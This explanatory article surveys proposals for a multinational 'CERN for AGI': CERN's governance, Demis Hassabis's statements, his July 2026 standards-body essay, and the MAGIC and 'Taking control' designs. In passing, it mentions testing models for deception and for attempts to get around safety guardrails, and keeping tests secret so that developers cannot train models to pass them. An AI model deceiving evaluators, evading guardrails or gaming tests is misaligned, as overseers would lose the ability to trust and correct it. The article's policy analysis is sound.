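# Proposals for a CERN-like multinational project to build the final stages of AGI

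## What is meant by a "CERN for AGI"?

A "CERN for AGI" is a proposed research project in which several governments would jointly take the last steps to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. The name comes from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of European states founded in 1954. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is the best-known advocate. Two designs are more detailed. Three authors published the first, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in October 2023. The philosopher William MacAskill set out the second, an "Intelsat for AGI" modelled on a satellite organisation instead of a laboratory, in January 2026.

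No government has set up such a project. Competing private companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems. Supporters of a CERN for AGI want a programme under joint public control to take over at least the final stages of AGI development.

### Training, weights and the last steps

Researchers use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so a system soon loses that status as better ones appear. Each system is built around a model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers. To train the model, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images and code through the network, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After very many rounds, the resulting numbers are the model weights. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model,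 even without the developer's consent.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in this process, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from a Brussels think tank, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10^25 FLOP. It also estimates that the largest training run of 2023 used about ten billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010. Developers kept buying more compute because larger models trained on more data have reliably turned out more capable. Better algorithms helped too, but the demand for compute is why frontier AI now needs data centres that cost billions.

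AI research is cognitive work, so AGI could do it. Each generation of systems would then help design the next, and progress might no longer depend on how fast human researchers work. Very fast progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion. It could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody else could close, and a flaw in one system could pass to its successors before people noticed it. Experts disagree about how fast this progress would be, since making chips and running experiments take time however capable the researcher is. The possibility is enough to explain why the proposals focus on the last steps to AGI rather than on AI research in general.

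### How CERN works

CERN took about five years to set up. In *All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert retells the official history, which he finds suspiciously diplomatic. At a conference in Lausanne in 1949, the French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a multinational laboratory. Five months later the American physicist Isidor Rabi brought in UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for science and culture, and 11 countries signed a first agreement 21 months after that. Twelve states signed the founding treaty in 1953, and it took effect on 29 September 1954, according to CERN's *Our Member States*.

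CERN has 25 members, the newest being Slovenia, which joined in 2025. Another 11 countries, including India and Brazil, are associate members. The United States and Japan have only observer status, which is limited to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator. Yugoslavia left CERN in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state's contribution is based on its average net national income over three recent years, though the members can adjust it for special circumstances. CERN puts total contributions for 2026 at 1.23 billion Swiss francs (CHF), with Germany paying 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.17%. Each state has one vote in the Council, which is made up of government and scientific delegates. The Council approves programmes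 and budgets and, according to CERN's *Our Governance*, appoints a Director-General to manage the laboratory, usually for five years. The treaty bars the Director-General and staff from taking instructions from any government.

CERN's budget is modest by the standards of the AI industry. It took in CHF 1,438 million in 2025 and spent CHF 1,398 million, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Members' contributions made up 85% of the income. Much of the budget goes into machines. CERN builds and runs the accelerators, and scientists from more than 600 institutes and universities come to use them. National funding agencies pay most of the cost of the experiments.

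The two treaty provisions that matter most for the comparison with AI are both in Article II. CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available. The four largest experiments at the collider submitted 253 papers between them in 2025, and the scientific community has access to more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of their data. Member states have also agreed to help the exchange of scientific and technical information, but no state has to share anything that it thinks would harm its own security.

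### Three different projects with the same name

People have used the label "CERN for AI" for projects that have little in common. The Simon Institute catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used it, according to the LessWrong essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, noted that proposals differ on design choices such as whether the project builds on private industry and whether it absorbs other AI development or runs alongside it. He was not sure that he wanted to keep using the term. Wright, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, found some proposals too vague to tell whether they aimed to make AI safer or more capable, and he worried that the famous name gives people a false sense that they know how to build the institution.

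People usually use "CERN for AGI" to mean a public research laboratory, a shared facility for safety research, or a single project that builds AGI.

One version is a **public research laboratory**, in which governments pay for computing power and scientists so that advanced work is not limited to companies, or to foreign companies. This version has got furthest in European politics. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, called for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does.

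The most developed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (2025), by Alex Petropoulos, Bálint Pataki and three colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a sequel to the think tank's 2024 report. It proposes a laboratory that would work on "trustworthy" general-purpose AI and devote at least a quarter of its resources to basic research, such as working out what happens inside a model. The laboratory would have two tracks. On the distributed track, programme directors would fund universities and companies across Europe, with wide freedom in choosing them, as at ARPA, the American defence research agency. Each director would first have to defend a plan through a three-month trial period, and each programme would end after five to seven years. On the in-house track, permanent teams at a central site, often under security restrictions, would handle projects that need close collaboration, such as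 training large models, and findings with a possible military or criminal use.

The security levels are separate from the tracks, though they mostly coincide. Juijn and colleagues borrowed a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 5 could plausibly stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers. Most of the laboratory's research would be open and sit at levels 1 and 2. Models above a set risk threshold, and sensitive work such as automated cyber defence, would sit at levels 3 and 4, with the weights stored centrally and accessible to few employees. Juijn and colleagues accepted that level 5 might become necessary as the systems grew more valuable.

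The Centre for Future Generations proposes admitting the EU, its close partners in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as founders. Full members would pay substantially more than partial members and would get votes and access to the secured research. Partial members would get only the less sensitive research. The centre estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Juijn and colleagues had earlier itemised a total of €31.5 billion. Of this, €13 billion would buy about 200,000 of the best Nvidia processors then available, and €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year, reflecting the need to compete with AI companies for staff.

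The plan owes much to CERN but does not adopt its legal form. It recommends a Joint Undertaking, a kind of public-private body that the EU can set up under its existing treaties, on the grounds that an intergovernmental treaty organisation would take too long to create. It cites the example of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, which was running ten months after it was proposed.

The plan does not try to bring the world's AGI development into one place. It aims for a laboratory capable of working at the frontier one day, but it also holds that the world needs several centres of innovation, and in 2024 the same team advised Europe not to try to beat the American companies at their own method. The LessWrong essay is harsher, arguing that without a pause elsewhere, such a laboratory ends up as one more developer, two or three generations behind the leaders. That objection is strong if the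 aim is to control how AGI arrives, but weaker if the aim is to try neglected research directions or to keep some expertise in public hands, which are most of what the centre is asking for.

A newer proposal of the same kind, *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026), calls for publicly funded frontier AI for academic researchers. The number theorist Dimitris Koukoulopoulos made it in September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI had used an internal model stronger than any it sold, and Koukoulopoulos feared that only people close to the companies would be able to work with the best tools. Under his proposal, every researcher would have free basic access, and projects that needed more computing power would apply for it. He also wanted a guarantee that unpublished ideas typed into a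 system would not resurface in someone else's result. He suggested Canada and the EU as the natural partners. He conceded that public AI could not stop companies from chasing scientific results, and asked only for an independent alternative strong enough to matter.

**A shared facility for safety research.** In this version, companies continue to build the models, and the international body arranges for outside researchers to examine them. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, has suggested that a CERN for AI might broker access to cutting-edge systems, so that researchers could compare their safety, biases and robustness in a way no single company could. The leading companies have already promised some access to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts how much those promises are worth without regulation to back them. This version is perhaps the closest to daily life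 at CERN, where visiting scientists share an instrument that their own universities could not own. Unlike CERN, which owns its collider, such a facility would depend on companies, or on laws that bind them, for access to the models it studies.

**A single project that builds AGI.** Governments would pool money, chips and researchers, train the decisive models themselves, and hold the weights. Some versions would also require everyone else to stop frontier work. A public laboratory would add another developer and a testing facility would add an inspector, but a single project would change who develops AGI. It therefore raises questions about votes, bans and the concentration of power that the other two can largely avoid. From here on, "CERN for AGI" refers only to this kind of project.

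### How far the comparison holds

CERN is an attractive model because governments that had recently been at war agreed to run a laboratory together, and it lasted. Cooperation was easier because the results were public and had little direct commercial or military value, and because the work needed machines that no European country wanted to pay for alone.

An AGI project would differ from CERN most plainly in what it could publish. CERN can publish almost everything because a rival who reads the mass of the Higgs boson is no closer to owning a 27-kilometre collider. In AI, the expensive work produces the model's weights, and publishing them gives the capability to anyone with enough chips. The European plan favours openness, but it would release only early models freely, license the weights of riskier ones to approved firms, and offer the most dangerous only as a service run on the laboratory's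 own computers. An AGI project's models would start in that last category. Foreign intelligence services would presumably make every effort to steal the weights, and only level 5 on RAND's security scale is meant to withstand such an attack. The project could still publish some of its output, including methods for testing models and much of the research on understanding them, but not the AGI's weights, unless its members were willing to let everyone run AGI, including hostile states and criminals.

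CERN's work has little commercial value. In 2025 it earned CHF 4.0 million, less than 0.3% of its revenue, from knowledge transfer, which means passing its technology to others. The World Wide Web, which began at CERN in 1989 as a way for physicists to share information, is an enormous exception, but it was a by-product, and no member had joined in the hope of a share in it. Members of an AGI project would be pooling their money to build something commercially valuable in itself. A system that can do essentially all cognitive work can do most of what people in offices do for pay, so members would have to decide early who may use it, who may sell it and who gets the proceeds, questions that CERN's founders could leave almost untouched.

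AGI research would also have military value. Juijn and colleagues expected even a European laboratory well short of AGI to be a lucrative target for espionage, because its research would matter for security as well as for business. CERN can easily keep its ban on military work because colliding protons has little military use. An AGI project could put the same ban in its treaty, but keeping it would be much harder, since a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software in order to repair them can also find flaws in an enemy's. Members would be promising not to use a capability they had already built, and each would want a way to check that the others kept the promise. They would also need to reconsider the exception for national security, because a state that may withhold whatever it considers sensitive could withhold most of what a joint AGI project needs from it.

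The cost argument for a joint project applies to some countries but not to the most important ones. It fits physics well, where CERN wants to build a larger collider to succeed the present one and the first phase alone would cost about €16 billion. According to heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update*, financing remains the greatest challenge, even after private donors pledged €860 million. Juijn and colleagues likewise argue that competing in large general-purpose AI models would cost more than any single European government or company could afford.

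American companies, however, were already spending such sums on their own. In January 2025, as the Centre for Future Generations noted, OpenAI and its partners announced $100 billion for data centres under the name Stargate, though they had yet to secure the money, and Microsoft's chief executive said that his company would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. Microsoft's figure alone is more than 40 times what CERN spent in 2025. The CERN of the 1950s offered its members a machine they could not have had otherwise. A CERN for AGI could make the same offer to Canada or the Netherlands, but the United States already has the machines, and its government would be giving up part of its lead. The case for American membership would have to rest on safety, avoiding a race with China, or keeping allies close, and it would be harder to make because those benefits are less certain than a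 finished collider.

Another difference is that CERN never needed anyone else to stop doing physics. Under its treaty, CERN's laboratories are to cooperate with national ones and avoid duplicating their work as far as they can. The United States has run large accelerators of its own throughout CERN's existence without making CERN's results less useful. But if AGI is dangerous to build in haste, or if the first to build it gains a lasting advantage, a rival AGI project poses a problem that a rival collider never did.

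An AGI project could still borrow CERN's contributions tied to national income, its staff that answers to no single government, and its decades of practice in getting scientists from rival countries to work on one machine. These would help states run a joint laboratory once they want one. CERN's history is much less useful for persuading a country that is already ahead to join, or for stopping the developers who stay outside, because its founders had to do neither.

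## Who has called for one, and what does Demis Hassabis propose?

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and ran it until the summer of 2026. He has spoken in favour of a CERN for AGI several times in interviews, but he has never published a plan for one. In a July 2026 essay, his only detailed policy proposal, he proposed an American-led body that would test frontier models while companies continued to build them.

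### The first calls, in 2023

In an April 2023 essay for the Financial Times, the British investor Ian Hogarth, who soon became head of the UK government's AI taskforce, described an "island" for building what he called God-like AI. Researchers would work there in a single highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Every other attempt would be illegal, a restriction later authors call exclusivity because only the joint project may do frontier work. Companies could sell the results only once the systems were provably safe. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research.

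A month later three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, about systems far more capable than AGI. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. For example, major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. They also expected the world to need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, for any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. They described the joint project in half a sentence and did not say who would belong to it or run it.

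Hassabis gave an interview in October 2023, the month the MAGIC proposal came out and shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that he wanted international bodies like CERN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research but does none of its own. DailyAI's *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) reported that he compared the risks of AI to climate change, saying governments had taken too long to respond to climate change and could not afford the same delay with AI.

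He saw these as stages. Governments would start with something like the IPCC, later add a CERN for AI safety, and perhaps one day create an auditor like the IAEA. This CERN would do safety research, so it is the shared facility described earlier, not a project to build AGI.

### From safety research to the "final steps"

In February 2025 Hassabis proposed a more ambitious "CERN for AGI", an international research collaboration on the frontier of AGI development, meant to make that development as safe as possible. He paired it with two other bodies. One, like the IAEA, would monitor unsafe projects and deal with them. The other would be a kind of technical United Nations, through which many countries would have a say in how to use the systems. Two months later, *AGI by 2035?* (Ibon, 2025) mentioned the research collaboration and the monitoring body but not the technical United Nations.

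This is the fullest arrangement he has described. It may allow other projects to exist alongside the joint one, because an inspectorate that looks for unsafe projects would otherwise have little to inspect. Hassabis did not say that all other projects would have to stop.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris that same month, where the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the closing statement, Hassabis told Axios that rules for AI had to be international because nations would otherwise compete. He said governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part. But he had no specific method for bringing them together, and he thought the world's record on climate change was a bad sign.

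In an April 2025 interview for TIME, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis what kept him up at night. Hassabis named international standards and cooperation, among companies and researchers as well as countries, "as we get towards the final steps of AGI". He did not mention CERN. On 2 June 2025, at the South by Southwest festival in London, he said that anything meaningful would need international cooperation, because so many countries were doing the research or hosting the data centres, and that this looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". According to the news agency report carried by ABS-CBN, *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025), he called for "smart, adaptable regulation". The report does not mention a joint laboratory.

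His clearest statement came in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause in developing larger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always dreamed of researchers collaborating once AGI was close. He described an international equivalent of CERN, where the best minds in the world would do "the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". Philosophers, social scientists and economists would work with the technologists to find out what people want from the technology and how it could benefit everyone.

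Chang had asked about a pause, and Hassabis responded by proposing a laboratory, without explaining how the two fit together. He may have meant that companies would have to pause before the joint work could begin, that they would do the joint work during the pause, or only that both would be good. In the same interview he described a more modest fallback, cooperation between the heads of the leading companies. He said he was on good terms with nearly all of them and mentioned work with Anthropic on safety and security.

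By April 2026, Hassabis was talking more about the joint project's purpose than about the project itself. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on a public conversation in London between Hassabis and his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby. Hassabis said he had a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered much more than the commercial race. He had expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for its first four or five years, but now, he said, "We're only one actor in this", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories. He still "ideally" wanted more international coordination on safety, but thought geopolitics made it very hard. He would have preferred the joint project he had described at Davos, and in London he was explaining why the industry had taken a different path.

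### What Hassabis has left open

A CERN for AGI would need member countries, but Hassabis has described only its staff. "All the best minds in the world" could work in a laboratory that belonged to three governments or to a hundred. In these interviews he does not name a founding country or say whether China would join. He said in London that the people making AI should not all come from 20 square miles of the United States, and at Davos that even an agreement covering the whole West would be no use by itself. The Davos remark implies that China must be party to some agreement, but that could be a set of minimum standards without membership in the laboratory.

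Hassabis has said even less about votes and ownership. The UN-like body he described in February 2025 would give many countries a voice in how to use the systems, but he did not say whether it could overrule the scientists or who would hold the model weights. It is equally unclear whether the philosophers and economists would advise the people in charge or be among them.

A joint project would presumably need **Google DeepMind's researchers, chips and best models**. Hassabis has also not said whether Google would hand them over, license them or keep a separate programme running. He could not decide this alone, since Google owns DeepMind.

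An earlier promise gives some reason for caution. Perrigo recounts that Hassabis obtained a pledge from Google in 2014 that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. Ten years later, Google had dropped the pledge and was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to militaries, including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis defended the change by saying that the world had become more dangerous and that anyone could now download models nearly as good. Both reasons would apply more strongly to AGI, so a company's goodwill would be a weak basis for a project that is supposed to keep CERN's ban on military work.

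The **starting point** is unclear too. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which is stricter than the work-based definition given earlier. In the TIME interview, he proposed testing whether a system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. By that standard, a system could do most office work, and a good deal of AI research, without being AGI. In the same interview, he said he thought an automated researcher that contributed meaningfully to AI research was a few years away, and AGI perhaps five to ten.

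That order matters for a project limited to the final steps. If the project began only when his kind of AGI was within reach, automated researchers might already have started an intelligence explosion inside the companies. To act before that, governments would have to take over while the companies were still selling useful products and most voters saw no emergency. No agreed signal exists for either moment. People even dispute whether AGI has already arrived. In September 2026 Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, told the Financial Times that it was premature to say it had.

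### The standards body of July 2026

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). He described this body in much more detail than he had ever given for a CERN-like project. FINRA is a non-profit organisation that regulates American brokers (Deutscher 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). The firms it regulates fund it, and the government's Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

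The AI version would first choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". The body would update the benchmarks as models improved. Models below the thresholds, including most of those built by start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Frontier Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, for signs of deception, and for attempts to get around safety guardrails. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security issues. Frontier Labs would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so developers could not train a model to pass them. It would also encourage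 labs to publish technical details, vet key staff, protect their computers and put enough money into safety research.

Once the tests had proved effective, passing them would become compulsory before any model could be deployed in the American market, including foreign models and models whose weights anyone can download. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs.

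Hassabis hoped to have his proposed AI watchdog running before the end of 2026, and had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He told Axios that independent experts, such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, should hold most of the seats on the board. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wanted Washington to regulate their companies. He differed from Hassabis mainly over who should have the authority, and preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models.

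| | Joint project (Davos, January 2026) | Standards body (essay, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds AGI | The world's best scientists, together | Competing companies, as now |
| Main task | Taking the final steps to AGI | Testing models before release |
| Who sets it up | Not stated | The United States |
| Who pays | Not stated | Mostly the companies |
| Power over other developers | Not stated | None at first, then control of access to the US market, and a coordinated slowdown if needed |
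| Role for people outside the companies | Philosophers, social scientists and economists help work out what AI is for | Independent experts and open-source representatives sit on the board |

The standards body would be far easier to create than a CERN-like project. It needs one government instead of many, it can start without a law, and no company has to give up its models or its profits. Hassabis talked about setting it up in months, while CERN took five years.

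It would also do much less about the last steps to AGI. A test before release catches a dangerous model before it reaches customers, but a company can use a model internally for a long time without releasing it, and may get the most value from it that way if the model is good at AI research. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came from an unreleased model. Only the coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's plan would apply to such a model, and he mentions it in a single clause. He does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what the labs would have to do less of, or how anyone would check.

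Requiring tests for access to the American market would put strong pressure on foreign developers, but some could avoid it. A Chinese company that wants American customers would have to submit its models for testing, but one that sells elsewhere, or publishes its weights for anyone to download, could ignore the rule. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. If he is right, testing models for the American market would leave a large part of the problem unsolved. So would a joint project, unless its members could also restrain developers outside it.

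### Has he replaced the CERN idea?

Hassabis does not mention CERN or a joint project in the July essay. He calls the American body a "strong starting point for creating shared international standards". He hopes it would lead other countries to agree on how to manage the most serious risks and give everyone access to the benefits. He also writes of bringing the best minds together, which sounds like his remarks at Davos, but he does not name an institution that would do this.

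At Davos, Hassabis said that stopping would be useless unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. A standards body might produce those, but he has not connected the two proposals himself. Nor has he said that he has given up on a CERN for AGI. The essay is evidence of what he thought governments could do in 2026, but not that he was planning a joint project or had abandoned the idea.

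His priorities since then have matched the essay. By mid-August he had stepped back from running Google DeepMind day to day and was using the change to press for independent oversight of the most powerful models, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026). He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent. The new position may give him more time for diplomacy, but it also means someone else runs the daily work that a joint project would have to absorb.

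In September Hassabis became one of three directors of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI, alongside Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reported that the first essays covered economic policy, the transparency of models' reasoning, global access and human flourishing. *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l'AGI* (24matins, 2026) identified the main ideas as independent testing and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown of the leading models, both of which were already in the July essay. Manyika told Curi that he did not know how to think about safety country by country, since everybody would use the technology. His argument supports international action, but that could mean common standards as easily as a common laboratory. The institute says its essays "should not be read as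 Google's official view".

### Is this easy for a competitor to say?

The journalist Robert Wright was unimpressed by the applause Hassabis received after Davos. In a newsletter that New Savanna quotes, he pointed out that agreeing to pause if all your competitors do is "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects them to agree any time soon. Hassabis could present himself as the responsible one while Google DeepMind kept training larger models.

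Hassabis had answered this in the interview, saying that if one company, one nation or even the whole West stopped, it would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. This reasonably explains why he does not stop alone, since a developer that stops gives up its influence over how AGI arrives while its rivals carry on. As a general claim it is perhaps too strong, because if the leaders stopped, they would at least delay progress at the frontier until others caught up.

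But the answer does not fully meet Wright's objection. Hassabis could commit himself further without stopping first. He could say publicly which countries would have to sign, what Google would contribute, and which training runs it would cancel once they had signed. Such an offer would let Google DeepMind stay in the race until the conditions were met, and it would give governments and rivals something to accept or refuse. He has not made one, and his proposal lacks the details it would need.

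The standards body is better evidence that Hassabis means it, because he spent months lobbying for rules that would apply to Google's own models and could delay their release. The plan is hardly a sacrifice, since large companies can comply with such rules more easily than small ones, and he told Axios that the "frontier" label would carry prestige. Still, a government could adopt the proposal, and Google would then have to follow it.

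People outside the race can call for a merger without inviting Wright's suspicion. Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before leaving the company, has no competing model to protect, or to contribute to a joint project. He argues that merging the frontier efforts into a single secure, safe and transparent project would have many benefits and should be explored much more seriously.

The people who do have such models became slightly more open to slowing down in September 2026. On 12 September Amodei said that the industry must slow down. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he was calling for slower releases of frontier models, not a pause. Legg told the Financial Times that the idea was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", and that capabilities must not outrun safety controls. His response was friendly but not a commitment,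 and both men were discussing when companies should release their models. A joint project would require those companies to stop building the models separately, which is much harder to agree on.

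## What do the two most detailed designs contain?

MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI specify much that Hassabis has left open, including who would do the work and where. MAGIC would move frontier development out of the companies and into an isolated laboratory. Under the Intelsat plan, governments would instead hire the companies to train larger models than they otherwise would.

### MAGIC's four characteristics

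Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that examining a model after training can be too late, because a system might improve rapidly while still in training. Overseers would therefore have to watch the training and be able to abort it. Many proposals for governing AI, including the standards body Hassabis proposed in July 2026, rely on examining models after training. The three authors conclude that one closely supervised institution, MAGIC, should do all advanced AI work, and that governments should ban it everywhere else.

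They call the term AGI contested and do not settle on a definition, though they quote OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The exact definition matters little because a limit on training compute would determine which projects were reserved for MAGIC.

MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. It would be exclusive in that only MAGIC could lawfully train a model above the limit. Member states would order cloud-computing companies, whose machines almost all AI developers use, to block larger training runs. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before, as could safety research outside MAGIC, such as research on what happens inside a model. In one version, MAGIC would give outside researchers remote access to computing power.

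MAGIC's mandate would be to build advanced models, putting safety ahead of capability and speed. Its security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons site. It would be collective because states would create it by treaty and share what it produced. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many states as possible to join the ban, but only a small, carefully chosen group of scientists to do the most advanced research. A country could therefore give up its own frontier work without any of its citizens having access to MAGIC's models.

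### The site and the staff

MAGIC's most sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks and would run on specialised encrypted hardware. Patrols, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building. Scientists would have to pass strict background checks and accept monitoring of their private lives, and each would know only part of the programme. Anyone who broke a secrecy agreement could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues want the facility in a secure and politically neutral country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China.

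Non-compete clauses would also bar scientists from taking similar jobs after they left. If the ban worked, these clauses would add little, since no other employer could lawfully offer similar work. They would matter if a country outside the treaty were hiring, but a contract signed in Singapore would be hard to enforce there. The ban would do more to attract and keep staff, because people who wanted to work on the most capable systems could not do so elsewhere.

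The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. It is a poor precedent because, although the American public knew nothing about the project, the Soviet Union had informants inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The first Soviet atomic bomb was largely a copy of the American design. MAGIC would face the same kind of opponent, and a file of model weights is easier to smuggle out than the plans and materials for a bomb.

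Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than a single group in one place. They therefore describe a variant with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, and accept that this would be harder to secure and control. Scientists at one laboratory could also try to break a model that another had declared safe, an advantage they do not mention. They also suggest that researchers need not move to a single site, since much of the work can be done remotely. That is hard to reconcile with computers cut off from the outside world, unless MAGIC built a private network and guarded every office on it.

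### MAGIC's order of work

MAGIC would start from the largest models in existence, which in 2023 meant models like GPT-4. Its researchers would first try to redesign such a model so that they could understand how it worked and set reliable bounds on what it could do, whereas a company would normally go on to train a bigger one. Their first goal would be a system that matched existing capabilities and was provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable systems. If they could not prove that a system was safe, they would stop building and wait indefinitely for new evidence or a breakthrough.

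Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that the science behind this was thin. They name two possible approaches, but had little empirical evidence for either. In "cognitive emulation", a system would imitate human reasoning closely enough that people could predict its limits. In an "open agency" design, developers would separate the part of a system that models the world from the part that plans and acts. They thought that neither could compete with an ordinary model trained on more computing power, so a developer who chose a safer design would lose customers to one who did not. The plan needs exclusivity because, without a ban, nobody could afford to build the safer systems intended for MAGIC.

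The MAGIC paper does not say what would count as proof of safety. A mathematical proof needs an exact statement of what the system must never do, and no one knows how to write one for something as broad as harming people. A looser standard, such as strong evidence from many tests, would be easier to meet but would bring back the testing that the paper considers inadequate. Frontier models are also now far more capable than GPT-4, the paper's starting point, so a MAGIC founded today would have to prove the safety of much stronger systems to match what companies already sell.

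Progress on safety could be dangerous. For example, getting the same capability from a smaller network makes a model easier to understand, but if the method leaked, a developer could apply it to the largest networks and get a much more capable system. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

MAGIC would first release the results of narrow scientific work, following the example of AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It would build systems for single tasks, such as finding treatments for cancer, check that the results posed no danger, and give them to all its members. Sharing them would add almost no cost. General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe enough, and member states could then use them to automate much of their economies. It is unclear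 how this order fits with the plan to begin by redesigning general models. MAGIC could do both at once, but the proposal has no plan for dividing staff or computers between them.

*We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, Miotti's essay for a general audience, compares the arrangement to research on lethal pathogens. Governments ban some of that research or confine it to laboratories with very high biosafety levels, while ordinary drug research continues under regulators' supervision. The comparison works for containment but not for sharing benefits, because pathogen laboratories do not have to produce commercially valuable organisms for their members to share.

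### What the MAGIC proposal leaves out

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a global ban is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. They present MAGIC as one possible scenario and suggest that it could develop from national bans in the United States and a few other countries.

The MAGIC proposal contains no voting rule, so readers cannot tell how members would choose a director, approve a more capable system or settle a dispute over benefits. It also has no budget and does not explain how MAGIC would obtain the companies' models, which it would need from the first day. Governments could buy the models, seize them or train their own copies, and each course would meet different resistance from the companies.

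These gaps matter more for MAGIC than they would for an ordinary laboratory. CERN's Council can disagree about a new collider while physicists elsewhere continue their work. If MAGIC's members deadlocked, frontier AI development would stop worldwide. People who think AGI is too dangerous to build may welcome that, but members that joined for the cancer treatments might leave.

### What *Taking control* adds

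In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposes that MAGIC be a regulator as well as a laboratory. The paper first came out in October 2023, with recommendations for the AI Safety Summit the next month. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) credits the paper to Miotti and the policy researcher Akash Wasil, but the revised version of September 2025 names only Miotti.

In this version, MAGIC would sort AI development into three tiers by training compute. It would not control the lowest tier, which contains most AI development. Developers in the middle tier would need approval from a regulator that MAGIC had certified. Only MAGIC could work in the top tier. It would adjust the boundaries between tiers as better algorithms made smaller training runs more dangerous.

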